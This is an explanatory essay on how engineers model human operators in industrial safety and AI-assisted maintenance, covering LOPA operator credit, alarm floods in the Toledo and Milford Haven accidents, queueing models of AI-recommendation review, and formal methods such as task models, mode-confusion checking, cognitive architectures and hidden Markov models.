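In *Industry 5 and the Human in Human-Centric Manufacturing*, Briken, Moore and colleagues (2023) looked for such habits in engineers' own writing. They searched an online preprint repository for papers from 2011 to 2022 that mentioned both people and warehouses. Engineers they had interviewed considered this repository the most useful source for daily work. The search returned 1,130 results. After removing irrelevant papers, they rated the remaining 34 on a scale from 1 (no human included) to 5 (the human as the main focus). Fourteen scored 1 or 2, meaning that people were absent or a minor variable, nine scored 3, and eleven scored 4 or 5.

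Briken and colleagues then read those eleven papers closely and found that even in these, the worker was usually a generalised human whose intentions the system had to predict. The papers described workers more often as fallible, vulnerable or an obstacle than as an asset, and portrayed robots as working around the clock, apparently without maintenance. None gave workers a say in decisions. Some left out heart-rate monitoring to keep the model simple, and one tested a system for supervising warehouse robots on students with an average age of 24.

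The study gives direct evidence of how some engineers represent workers, but it covers only warehousing and one repository, and its close reading depends on the researchers' interpretation. It also found a change over time, with all eleven high-scoring papers dating from the last three years of the search. But a system can predict where a worker will walk without accounting for how much time they have to check its instructions.

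### Who pays for the modelling

Engineers may know that the operator matters and still have no budget for studying the operator's work. Briken and colleagues interviewed six people, from doctoral researchers to a company's chief executive, and found that industry targets and the outcomes expected by funders limited the scope of projects. Interviewees agreed that users should take part where possible, but the "user" was often the client who bought the system rather than the worker exposed to it.

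*The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2026) argues that early costs and hard-to-quantify risks deter companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, from designing work around people, even though doing so can pay off in the long run. Companies concentrate on the technology instead and rely on employees to adapt informally. Hirsch-Kreinsen adds that the design of industrial work is now a secondary concern in German research funding. The essay draws selectively on research and on the author's long involvement in German industrial policy, so it offers a plausible explanation but does not measure the effect.

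Neither source examined tenders or project budgets, which would most directly show whether buyers reward technical performance over attention to the operator. Operators' workarounds may also hide the problem from those who pay for the system. If the compressor operator learns which forecasts to distrust and keeps a private list of unreliable sensors, the system appears to work as designed, so the project team has no failure to investigate and no reason to pay for a better model.

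### The case for leaving people unmodelled

Sometimes an engineer is right not to model the operator in detail. McRuer and Krendel held that an engineering model needs only the variables that matter for its purpose. Extra variables can make a model worse. Mulder and colleagues say that one sophisticated family of pilot models, based on optimal control theory, has too many parameters to validate by experiment. An engineer who guesses many of an operator's parameters may get a precise answer that nobody can check. But McRuer and Krendel also insisted that intuition cannot show which variables are irrelevant. The modeller has to list the candidates and establish their influence by experiment or theory, so the case for simple models does not justify leaving out the operator's workload without checking whether it matters.

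Hollnagel and Dekker, the critics of "folk" models, object to treating people as components at all. Their paper *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024) contrasts work as imagined, which is what designers and managers think happens, with work as done. The two always differ, and people close the gap by varying what they do. The paper describes a study of heart surgery in which anaesthesia teams had to relabel channels and rearrange a new monitoring display before every operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although it was nothing like the machine's default, and a model based on the manual would have missed the work of setting it up.

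Their argument is a problem especially for formal models. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a machine as a finite automaton, which has sets of inputs, outputs and internal states, and rules that determine the next state and output. A modeller who describes an operator this way has to list the possible responses in advance, but a company may keep the operator precisely to handle situations the list doesn't cover. In those situations the simulated operator fails where a real one might improvise. If the modeller instead adds a rule that "the operator solves the problem", the simulation shows success without any grounds for it.

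This is a good reason not to trust a model that claims to predict an operator's judgement, but a weaker reason to leave out the conditions under which the operator has to judge. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves discuss the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software that the pilots did not know about forced the nose down. Without that information, the pilots' adaptability was of little use. Hollnagel and Dekker also recommend studying what determines how people work and keeping the variation within acceptable limits. They rely on case studies and accidents, which show that improvisation can be essential but not how often it succeeds.

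An engineer can calculate how long an operator has to find a solution without specifying what the solution will be. On the busy night in the compressor plant, the other alarms and the phone call leave the operator four minutes to check the forecast and think of a remedy. The operator would have eight minutes if the manager dropped the rule about phoning first.

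## What does the omission cost in oversight?

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a widely used method for deciding whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident, does include the operator, but usually as a single number. Engineers estimate how often the accident would begin, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. An operator who responds to an alarm can count as a safeguard. The customary value is 0.1, meaning that the operator is assumed to fail one time in ten, regardless of workload.

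### Where the figure of 0.1 comes from

The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article on an engineering trade site, gives the value of 0.1 only if the alarm is independent of whatever starts the accident. The alarm must not share a sensor, valve or network with the part that fails. If the alarm relies on the compressor's pressure sensor and that sensor sticks, even an alert operator will hear no alarm.

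The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same number as a boundary. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm function as "low integrity" if it reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. A company that claims a larger reduction must treat the whole function, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard. The guidance explicitly excludes operator reliability, as well as methods for estimating human error, because those methods need expert users and are open to mistakes. The most favourable figure a company can claim without meeting the stricter standard is therefore 0.1, but claiming it does not show that the company's own operators achieve it.

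A failure probability of 0.1 is also harder to achieve than it looks, because HSE's definition of an alarm function includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out the operator's command. If the equipment fails 3% of the time, the operator can fail only about 7% of the time before the whole function's probability of failure exceeds 0.1.

Working conditions make this harder. According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a consultancy paper, operators responding to a problem almost always have other tasks under way, although most tasks in chemical plants are fairly simple, with one action per step.

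The operator still deserves some credit. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) argues that people can be a great safeguard because they can diagnose a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. In the compressor plant, an operator who knew about the refitted vibration sensor could do this. But the credit an operator deserves depends on conditions, and the number assigned to it stays the same when those conditions change.

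### The compressor's risk, calculated twice

Suppose that a blocked pipe raises the compressor's outlet pressure to a dangerous level once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm sounds, and the operator should stop the machine. If the operator fails to do so, a relief system should release the gas safely, and it fails one time in a hundred. With the customary credit for the operator, the yearly chance of a burst pipe is

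0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Now let the operator's failure rate depend on workload. In calm conditions the operator fails 5% of the time. In an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive in a short time than an operator can assess, the operator fails 80% of the time. If floods fill 5% of working time, the average failure rate over the year is

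0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0875,

or about 0.09. An engineer who checked the customary figure against this average would conclude that 0.1 was slightly cautious.

But the plant needs the operator at particular moments, and those moments are not spread evenly over the year. A blocked pipe disturbs the flow, temperature and pressure in other equipment, which sets off further alarms. If 60% of dangerous events come with a flood, the failure rate that matters is

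0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.50.

The yearly risk is then 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, five times the first answer. With these failure rates, the credit of 0.1 is justified only if at most about 7% of dangerous events come with a flood.

The difference can change the design. If the company accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000, the plant needs no further protection according to the first calculation, but it does according to the second. An independent automatic trip that fails one time in ten would reduce the risk to 1 in 20,000, even if the operator fails half the time.

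### Alarms that come all at once

An alarm flood usually means more than ten alarms in ten minutes. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), gives figures for one control-room console before the fire and on the day it happened.

| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms |
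|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| March | 8.13 | 1.32% |
| July (restart after an outage) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September (day of the fire) | 254.50 | 68.75% |

An operator who started work on the console in January would have seen almost no floods for months. On 20 September the console was in flood for nearly twelve hours before the fire.

Industry targets can hide this pattern. The International Society of Automation recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. As the CSB points out, 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours, so a plant can meet the target even if one operator faces a flood lasting nearly a whole shift. The standard sets no target for the length or peak of a single flood.

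A different guide, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, does cover the period just after a plant upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with", and says operators are very likely to abandon the alarm system if there are more than 100. In the two hours before the fire, the Toledo console received between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes.

These figures support the assumption that floods and dangerous events come together, but they do not establish that the true share is 60%, because they cover one console at one refinery, which investigators examined because of the accident. The ten-alarm threshold also does not measure how often an operator misses a critical alarm during a flood, which is the number needed for a risk calculation. Engineers have long recognised that floods and operator failures are connected. The conference abstract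 *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists floods and nuisance alarms among the problems that affect an operator's probability of failure on demand.

### More recommendations than minutes

An AI system can overload people without setting off an alarm. Suppose the compressor plant's software issues 60 maintenance recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and each takes ten minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 600 minutes, but the shift has only 480, so even an operator who did nothing else would leave twelve unchecked.

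In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, this problem becomes a model of a queue. Tasks arrive at a rate *λ* and compete for the attention of one team, which can supply *C* hours of attention per hour. A task done by hand takes *τ*ₕ on average. If AI produces a first answer, a person spends a time *r* reviewing it. With probability *p*(*r*), an error escapes the review and comes back later as extra work, which takes *μ* on average. The AI route therefore takes

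*τ*ₐ = *r* + *p*(*r*)*μ*.

AI reduces the team's load only if *τ*ₐ, the attention needed for review and expected rework, is less than *τ*ₕ, the attention needed to do the task by hand. How fast the software produces its answer does not matter. Separately, the total attention needed per hour must stay below the team's capacity, *C*, or the queue will keep growing.

In the compressor example, suppose that diagnosing a machine without AI takes 15 minutes and that a ten-minute review of an AI recommendation catches every error. AI then reduces the workload from 900 minutes to 600, but the team has only 480 minutes available. The manager might ask for six-minute reviews. If an error then escapes review in one case in ten and takes 40 minutes to correct, each recommendation takes an average of 6 + 0.1 × 40 = 10 minutes, and the workload is 600 minutes again.

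A better display might make six minutes enough to catch every error. The load would then fall to 360 minutes if all the tasks went through the AI. With a mixture of AI and manual diagnosis, the share going through the AI would have to exceed

(*λτ*ₕ − *C*) / (*λ*(*τ*ₕ − *τ*ₐ)) = (900 − 480) / (60 × 9) = 78%,

or 47 of the 60 tasks.

It also matters who does the rework. If the maintenance planner deals with the escaped errors, the control room's records show only six minutes per recommendation and the project looks like a success. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the AI route will appear to take less work than it does whenever the measurements exclude work that has moved to another team. A model with one operator and no planner would always leave out the planner's work.

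Average time is also a poor guide to waiting. In the model, the average wait before someone starts on a task is

*W* = *λq* / (2*C*(*C* − *λm*)),

where *m* is the average attention per task and *q* is the average of its square. Squaring gives great weight to the occasional very long task. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a manual task takes an hour on average and varies little. An AI-assisted task takes half an hour to review, but 15% of them come back with long corrections, so the average is 0.85 hours. When one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI, although AI has cut the work per task. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual queue is close to overload and AI shortens the wait from about five hours to three.

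The difference between 33 and 42 minutes could matter if a bearing will break in 40. However, the model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative. It also assumes that AI handles tasks that would have arrived anyway, but predictive maintenance may generate warnings about faults that nobody would have looked for until the machine failed. Those warnings can be valuable, but each one adds to the operator's work instead of replacing a manual diagnosis.

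### Why busy reviewers check less

Operators with too many recommendations have to choose which ones to check. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate what a rational reviewer would do. The reviewer glances at the AI's output, estimates the chance *π* that it is wrong, and checks it only if *π* exceeds

*π*\* = *θ* / (*κK*).

Here *K* is the loss from an escaped error, *κ* is how quickly review finds errors, and *θ* is the loss from the delay that a review causes to everything else in the queue. As the queue becomes more congested, *θ* rises and so does the threshold. The reviewer also spends less time on the outputs they still check.

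In a numerical example, risky outputs become more common while the rest of the workflow stays the same. Because risky outputs take longer to review, congestion increases, and the chance of error above which a recommendation gets checked rises from about 11% to 33%. A recommendation with a 25% chance of being wrong would then no longer be checked, even though mistakes have become more frequent.

Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer has no bias and simply has too little time, though an observer could easily take this for automation bias. They say their result is consistent with an earlier observation that complacency about automation grows under load. The cause matters when a plant looks for a remedy, because training people to be more sceptical might help with a bias, but an overloaded reviewer needs fewer recommendations or more colleagues. Counting missed errors cannot separate the two causes.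 A better test would be to give the same reviewers more time and see whether they check more.

The calculation assumes that operators can estimate risk and delay well enough to follow the rule, so it does not show how real operators behave. Tiredness, which fatigue-aware deferral is meant to model, could make their checks less accurate as well as less frequent.

### Milford Haven and the Boeing 737 MAX

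Three well-documented accidents show what can happen when a system relies on people in conditions its designers did not plan for. All three involved conventional automation rather than modern AI, so they do not show how often industrial AI fails. But an industrial AI system that issues warnings depends on the same kind of human response.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The operators had to work out what was wrong from screens that gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective. Attempts were made to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The company had also modified the plant without assessing the consequences.

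A control-room simulation with realistic alarms and screens could have revealed the first two difficulties. It would not have repaired the valve, and the decision whether to keep a troubled unit running depends partly on what an organisation expects from its staff.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after a false sensor reading caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise such a movement and counter it immediately. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but without the false reading that would have set off other alerts, so the assessment modelled pilots who had only one problem to deal with. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

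### Toledo, 20 September 2022

The fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* puts the damage at about $597 million, including loss of use, and the release at over 23,000 pounds of naphtha, a flammable liquid.

The naphtha overflowed from a tower in a gas-treatment unit into a drum meant to hold fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces. During the unit's design, engineers had considered an interlock that would have automatically closed the naphtha valve when the tower became too full. A project comment called the automatic closure "good design", but added that a generic LOPA required only a pressure-relief valve. CSB concludes that the design team may have deleted the interlock because it had not considered that the tower could overflow into the drum.

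A later hazard analysis did identify that possibility. It listed three kinds of safeguard: alarms for operators to respond to, pressure-relief valves, and automatic shutdowns on the furnaces. Only the operators could have stopped the overflow. The relief valves protected the tower from excess pressure but did not prevent it from overflowing, and the furnace shutdowns could act only after liquid had passed through the drum.

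Several units had been in trouble since early morning on the day of the fire. At 5:41 p.m. an operator in the control room opened the naphtha valve to relieve a high level in another vessel. The tower filled, and an operator temporarily removed its two high-level alarms from the screen, which the system allowed. At 6:10 p.m. the drum's own high-level alarm sounded. The console received 55 alarms between then and 6:17 p.m., about one every nine seconds, before an operator radioed colleagues outside to check the drum.

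The outside operators began draining the drum by hand, as they often did with other vessels. Later, two employees opened valves and removed a flange, releasing naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46 p.m., and the naphtha valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m.

Having too many alarms seems to be only part of the explanation. The call came seven minutes after the drum's alarm and 29 minutes before the fire. In a model that included only whether someone responded in time, this might have counted as a success. But the operators dealt with the level in the drum while the source of the liquid stayed open. They had no written procedure for a high level in the drum and no training in how to trace its cause.

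The control room also had an alarm that pointed to the cause. It indicated high flow from the gas-treatment unit into the drum. At 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. In the 75 minutes before the fire, six alarms produced nearly half of all the alarms on the console. Standard settings, such as a short delay before an alarm can repeat, could have removed many of the repeats, so the flood was partly due to the alarm system's design.

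The Toledo accident shows another limit of the LOPA calculation, which is that a single failure probability does not distinguish between an operator who does nothing and one who makes the situation worse. In the compressor example, a failed operator response leaves the danger unchanged and the relief system can still work, whereas at Toledo the response itself released the naphtha.

### What a better model could have revealed

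A model that included the operators could have shown at least two weaknesses at Toledo. One was that the refinery would depend on operators responding to alarms during upsets, when they were likely to respond most slowly. In its guidance on overfilling, BP already accepted an operator's response as a safeguard if there was enough time, and in its guidance on alarms, it warned that the largest alarm load typically follows a major upset. A calculation that made the operator's failure rate depend on alarm load would have combined these two points.

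The other weakness was in how the refinery assessed the task of draining the drum. Its hazard study looked for deviations in equipment, a method that may not examine how people do their jobs. The study considered a failure to drain a non-flammable mixture from the drum, but not the danger of draining flammable naphtha. A step-by-step analysis of the task would have had to cover what was in the drum, how the operators could tell, and where the liquid should go. The CSB concludes that a proper risk assessment of this task, with instructions and training, might have led employees to make different decisions.

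Better modelling of people would not have supplied everything that was missing. The original design team had overlooked a feature of the equipment, the overflow route through a bypass pipe. The refinery also had direct evidence of the danger, because naphtha had overflowed into the same drum through the same bypass in November 2019. Operators closed the naphtha valve before liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery's investigation led to actions to prevent a blockage elsewhere in the unit but none to prevent another overflow, and the company did not effectively tell the control-room operators about the incident.

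BP also had an older warning from its Texas City refinery, where a tower overflowed in 2005 and the explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180. The CSB then recommended a control-room display comparing the liquid entering a unit with the liquid leaving it. The Toledo operators had no such display for the tower. In these failures, BP did not act on information it already had. However, investigators knew the outcome, and many plants with similar gaps have presumably never had a serious accident, so the report cannot show how likely the fire was beforehand.

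ExxonMobil responded differently to Texas City, building a tool for ranking the risk of overfilling that included the probability that an operator would intervene effectively. The company applied the tool to about 500 vessels and found that 30% needed some form of mitigation. This example shows that a company could include operator response in this kind of assessment and act on the result. Operator response was only one of several factors in the tool, however, and the 30% figure does not show how much it contributed.

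After the Toledo fire, the refinery installed automatic draining for the drum and limited how far the naphtha valve can open, so it depends less on operators at both points. CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports that the owner now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly, tracks consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and identifies actions to reduce them.

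## How can an operator be modelled formally?

The owner of the Toledo refinery now counts the alarms that reach each console, but predicting how the operator will respond to them requires a model of the operator. Researchers have built four main kinds of model, which need different inputs and are used to answer different questions.

| Kind of model | What the modeller supplies | What the model gives |
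|---|---|---|
| Task model | The steps of a job and the conditions for starting each one | A proof that no modelled sequence leads to a specified danger, or an example of one that does |
| Cognitive architecture | General rules for memory, perception and action, plus knowledge of the job | Simulated behaviour, including some errors |
| Probabilistic model | The chances that a person can act, will act and will succeed | The probability of a correct intervention |
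| Learned model | Records of behaviour | An estimate of the person's current state or next action |

### Checking every path through a task

A task model splits a goal into activities and the activities into single actions. For the compressor operator, "respond to a stop recommendation" might consist of "check the forecast", "phone the manager" and "press stop". Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, turn such a hierarchy into a state machine. Every activity and action is ready, executing or done. If the three steps have to happen in order, "phone the manager" can start only when

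(parent = executing) and (previous step = done).

The modeller can add a precondition, such as "there is no emergency", as well as conditions for repeating or finishing an activity.

Bolton and colleagues' software translates the task into the input language of a model checker, a program that works through every state that the person, the machine and their surroundings can reach together. The engineer specifies something that must never happen. If it can happen, the program prints a counterexample, which lists the steps that lead to it. If it can't, the engineer has a proof that it won't happen as long as people follow the modelled task and the machine behaves as modelled.

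The main example is a driver who uses cruise control on a road that ends at a traffic light. The car must never be moving at the junction when the light is red. The model checker found a sequence of events that violates this requirement. The driver switches on cruise control, speeds up to get ahead of a merging car, then sees a red light and releases the accelerator. The car slows only to the cruising speed and continues through the light. The driver never departs from the modelled task, so the danger comes from how the task and the automation interact.

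*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by the same researchers, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes ways to add human error to these models. The software can generate variants in which the person skips, repeats or mistimes an action. The analyst sets a maximum number of errors to limit state explosion. Such checks revealed problems with a radiation therapy machine and a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief.

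The models insert errors without representing their causes, so a check can show that skipping the forecast would be dangerous, but not that an operator is more likely to skip it after ten hours at the desk. The review found little or no work on extracting workload, trust or timing from these proofs. Wang and Pinto describe a later attempt for air traffic control, which translates one simulated scenario into a state machine with clocks and checks similar scenarios for excessive task loads. The simulator then examines the checker's counterexamples in more detail.

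### When the operator has the wrong mode in mind

Automated equipment often has several modes, and the same button can do different things in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the equipment is in. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how to look for this confusion by running two state machines side by side, one for the equipment and one for the operator's beliefs about it.

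The example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One captain, told to climb to 5,000 feet, set that altitude on the autopilot. This armed a "capture" function that should level the aircraft off at that altitude. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and, as designed, disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and left nothing to end the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

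Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, its climb mode and whether capture is armed. A third variable holds a plausible belief, that capture stays on from the moment the pilot arms it until the aircraft arrives. Belief and reality agree if

believed capture = (capture armed) or (mode = levelling off).

A program called Murφ tried the possible events in every order and tested this condition after each one. In 0.24 seconds it found the captain's sequence, in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears its target altitude and the pilot selects a new rate of climb.

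Two other researchers had already found the problem by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby applied it, Murφ found a new mismatch, because telling the autopilot to hold its present altitude now disarmed capture, which the pilot did not expect. Rushby reversed that part of the repair, but another mismatch appeared when the pilot pressed the capture button twice. After one more change, no mismatches remained in any of the model's seven reachable states.

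Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about whether capture was armed flip at any moment. Adding a light that showed the actual state, and a rule that the pilot looks at it before acting, was enough to make the belief correct after every pilot action.

An operator's beliefs can't be observed directly, and Rushby assumed a plausible set instead of measuring real ones. The review by Bolton and colleagues cites the psychologist Donald Norman's warning that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for people to "run". A mismatch between the assumed beliefs and the system's behaviour is still a reason to re-examine the design, because it suggests that even a sensible, attentive operator would be surprised. But finding no mismatches does not show that real operators will understand the design. Rushby adds that the method cannot detect problems caused by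 excessive demands on attention.

### A hold button for the compressor

Suppose the compressor plant chooses the automatic stop with the sixty-second countdown. The designers add a "hold" button so the operator can keep the machine running while somebody checks the sensor. They also make the software start a new countdown whenever its forecast gets worse. The relevant facts are whether the machine will stop by itself and whether the operator expects it to.

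| Event | Machine will stop by itself | Operator expects a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Software warns about the bearing and starts a countdown | Yes | Yes |
| Operator presses "hold" | No | No |
| Forecast gets worse and a new countdown starts | Yes | No |

After the third event, the two columns differ. An operator who has turned away to phone the planner will be surprised when the compressor stops. In both this fault and the autopilot's, the automation cancels an earlier command without being instructed to.

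Keeping the hold in force until the operator releases it would fix this problem but create another. If the operator pressed the button because of the bearing and the software then detects a motor fault, the hold also blocks the motor countdown. The operator expects the machine to stop, but it does not. Separate holds for each fault, all listed on the screen, would remove both surprises.

A careful designer could find these two sequences on paper. With a dozen functions and several kinds of fault, there would be far too many orders of events to try by hand, so a model checker becomes worth the effort. The check needs the software's specification, the operating instructions and an informed guess about what a trained operator believes. It covers what the operator knows but not whether they have time to act, so the plant would still have to work out whether someone on a busy night can reach the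 button within sixty seconds.

### Simulating how people think

A cognitive architecture simulates human thinking in general, so the modeller has to add the knowledge a particular job requires. ACT-R, one of the best known, stores facts separately from the rules for using them. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) explains that ACT-R runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, it takes in information, selects a rule that fits the situation and carries out the next mental or physical action. Adjustable settings control how fast memories fade and how much randomness enters the choices.

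A simulated compressor operator would have facts about the plant and rules for dealing with alarms. The modeller could run it through a thousand busy nights and count how often it overlooked the bearing. The simulated memory would produce some errors without the modeller having to insert them.

But even a thousand runs may miss a case, so engineers who want to prove something about every run need a version of the model that a model checker can read. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, points out that neither ACT-R nor SOAR, another well-known architecture, has the formal definition this requires. Translating them takes specialists a long time, and they have to simplify the model first or it will have too many states. Askarpour found that the existing translations either depend on their case studies or simplify arbitrarily, so they can't be reused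 as a general method. SOAR also permits only one operation at a time, which does not suit a worker who signals to a robot while walking towards it.

Translation can still be worthwhile for a well-defined job. In one case that Wang and Pinto describe, researchers translated a SOAR model of how people and automation together handle air traffic contingencies into a state machine with continuous quantities. They used it to check safety as the automation took on more of the work.

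Programmable user models, which represent a person through goals, beliefs and possible actions, are simpler architectures and therefore easier to check. In an example from the review by Bolton and colleagues, a customer at a cash machine mainly wants money but also wants the card back. Researchers tried and failed to prove that the customer always achieves both goals, because a customer who has the money may consider the job finished and leave the card behind. The proof succeeded for a redesigned machine that returns the card before paying out.

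An operator could easily make the same mistake with the compressor's hold button. Keeping the machine running achieves the main goal, so the operator can easily forget to release the hold after the sensor check. A task model would reveal this error only if the analyst, or the software that generates errors, removed that step. A goal-based model also explains why people would leave out this step more readily than others. However, goal-based models are more complicated, and when Bolton and colleagues wrote their review, no study had compared how well the two approaches handle large systems.

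### Able to act, willing to act, and likely to succeed

An operator who correctly understands the state of the plant may still be away from the desk, reluctant to intervene or badly trained. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Moreno and Garlan use a scheme from security research to group such factors under three headings. Opportunity covers the conditions that allow a person to act. Willingness depends on temporary states such as stress, and capability depends on lasting attributes such as training.

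One test of the scheme used a model of an industrial system that collects data from wind towers and solar panels. When new devices overload the system, the software can activate a spare computer automatically or prompt a technician to install one. In the model, the technician's solution adds 150 data requests per second and the automatic one adds 80, at the same running cost. But the technician takes longer and may fail.

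Opportunity is a yes-or-no condition in this model, since the technician must be on site and not busy. If that condition holds, the probability of success is *w* × *c*. Willingness is

*w* = (10 − stress) / 10,

with stress on a scale from 0 to 10. Capability, *c*, depends on a training score from 0 to 1. It equals the score from 0.4 to 0.8, rises to 1 above that range, and falls to a third of the score below it. A technician with a stress level of 3 and a training score of 0.8 therefore succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

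Cámara and colleagues treat the situation as a game with an element of chance. The software and the technician play together for the best balance of performance and cost, and the environment plays against them. For each combination of stress and training, a model checker calculates the best score that the software and technician can guarantee. Always using the automatic method scored 112.75, and always asking the technician averaged 114.66. Choosing the better option for each combination raised the average to 118.17. The technician was the better choice in 45% of the combinations, but never when the training score was below 0.4.

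The researchers made up the formulas behind these results for illustration and left experiments with real people for later. The environment in this version only keeps time, so the game has no real opponent yet. The researchers also assume that the technician wants what the company wants. Cámara and colleagues plan to make people separate players, because people may have motives that conflict with policy.

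For the compressor, it is convenient to turn opportunity into a probability as well, namely the share of serious warnings that arrive when the operator is at the desk and free to respond. Suppose this is 0.9. Given the opportunity, the operator is willing to stop the machine 70% of the time, and a willing operator does the right thing 80% of the time. The chance of a correct intervention is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504,

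or about 50%, although no single factor is below 70%. The plant could try to raise any of the three. The figures below are invented.

| Change | Opportunity | Willingness | Capability | Correct interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50% |
| A colleague covers breaks and busy periods | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Simulator training on bearing faults | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 60% |
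| No blame for a needless stop made in good faith | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 65% |

Raising a factor by 0.1 helps most when that factor is the lowest of the three. Here it adds 7.2 percentage points for willingness, 6.3 for capability and 5.6 for opportunity. The operator is reluctant largely because they might be blamed, and changing that is the production manager's responsibility. A plant that assumed the problem was competence would pay for training and gain less from the same increase. The comparison leaves out the cost of each improvement, and willingness is probably the hardest factor to measure.

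Averages can also mislead when the factors rise and fall together. Suppose half the warnings come on calm nights, when the factors are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, and half on busy nights, when they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The averages are still 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply to about 50%. But the operator intervenes correctly 81% of the time on calm nights and 28% on busy ones.

One remedy is to make the probabilities depend on conditions. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes a model of an operator who points a drone's sensors at targets. The operator's accuracy depends on proficiency, workload (low or high) and fatigue, which a counter tracks. An operator dissatisfied with the images can make the drone circle again, so the best flight plan depends on the operator's imperfections. Cámara, Garlan and colleagues, in *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems*,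 likewise argue that software should take an operator's training, attention and ability into account when deciding whether to involve them.

Askarpour considers the lack of large, reliable datasets the main difficulty with probabilistic models of people, and suggests that companies and researchers pool their logs for each type of work, such as industrial assembly.

### Learning the operator's state from behaviour

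A plant can estimate some of these quantities from records of its operators at work. A common tool is the hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person moves between states nobody can see, and that each state makes certain visible behaviour more or less likely.

Suppose the compressor operator is either keeping up or overloaded, and that the software can see only whether they acknowledge each alarm promptly. Between one alarm and the next, an operator who is keeping up becomes overloaded 10% of the time, and an overloaded operator stays overloaded 80% of the time. Late responses make up 10% of all responses from an operator who is keeping up and 60% from one who is overloaded. If the chance of overload is 10% to begin with, by the next alarm it is

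0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

If the operator then responds late, the chance becomes

(0.17 × 0.6) / (0.17 × 0.6 + 0.83 × 0.1) = 0.55.

A second late response raises the estimate to 85%, and a prompt response after that brings it back to 50%. The software could use the estimate to hold back minor recommendations or to call a colleague.

However, "overloaded" is only the modeller's label for a pattern in the data. An operator who responds late may be on the phone to the manager about the one important alarm. Another may acknowledge all the alarms at once without reading them, and the model would classify this operator as keeping up.

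In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) include a hidden Markov model in a support system for control rooms, which they developed through experiments with 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They propose using process and interface logs to predict, during an upset, whether the operator will handle it successfully. If the predicted chance of failure is high, the software could offer more help or ask for approval to carry out the recovery itself.

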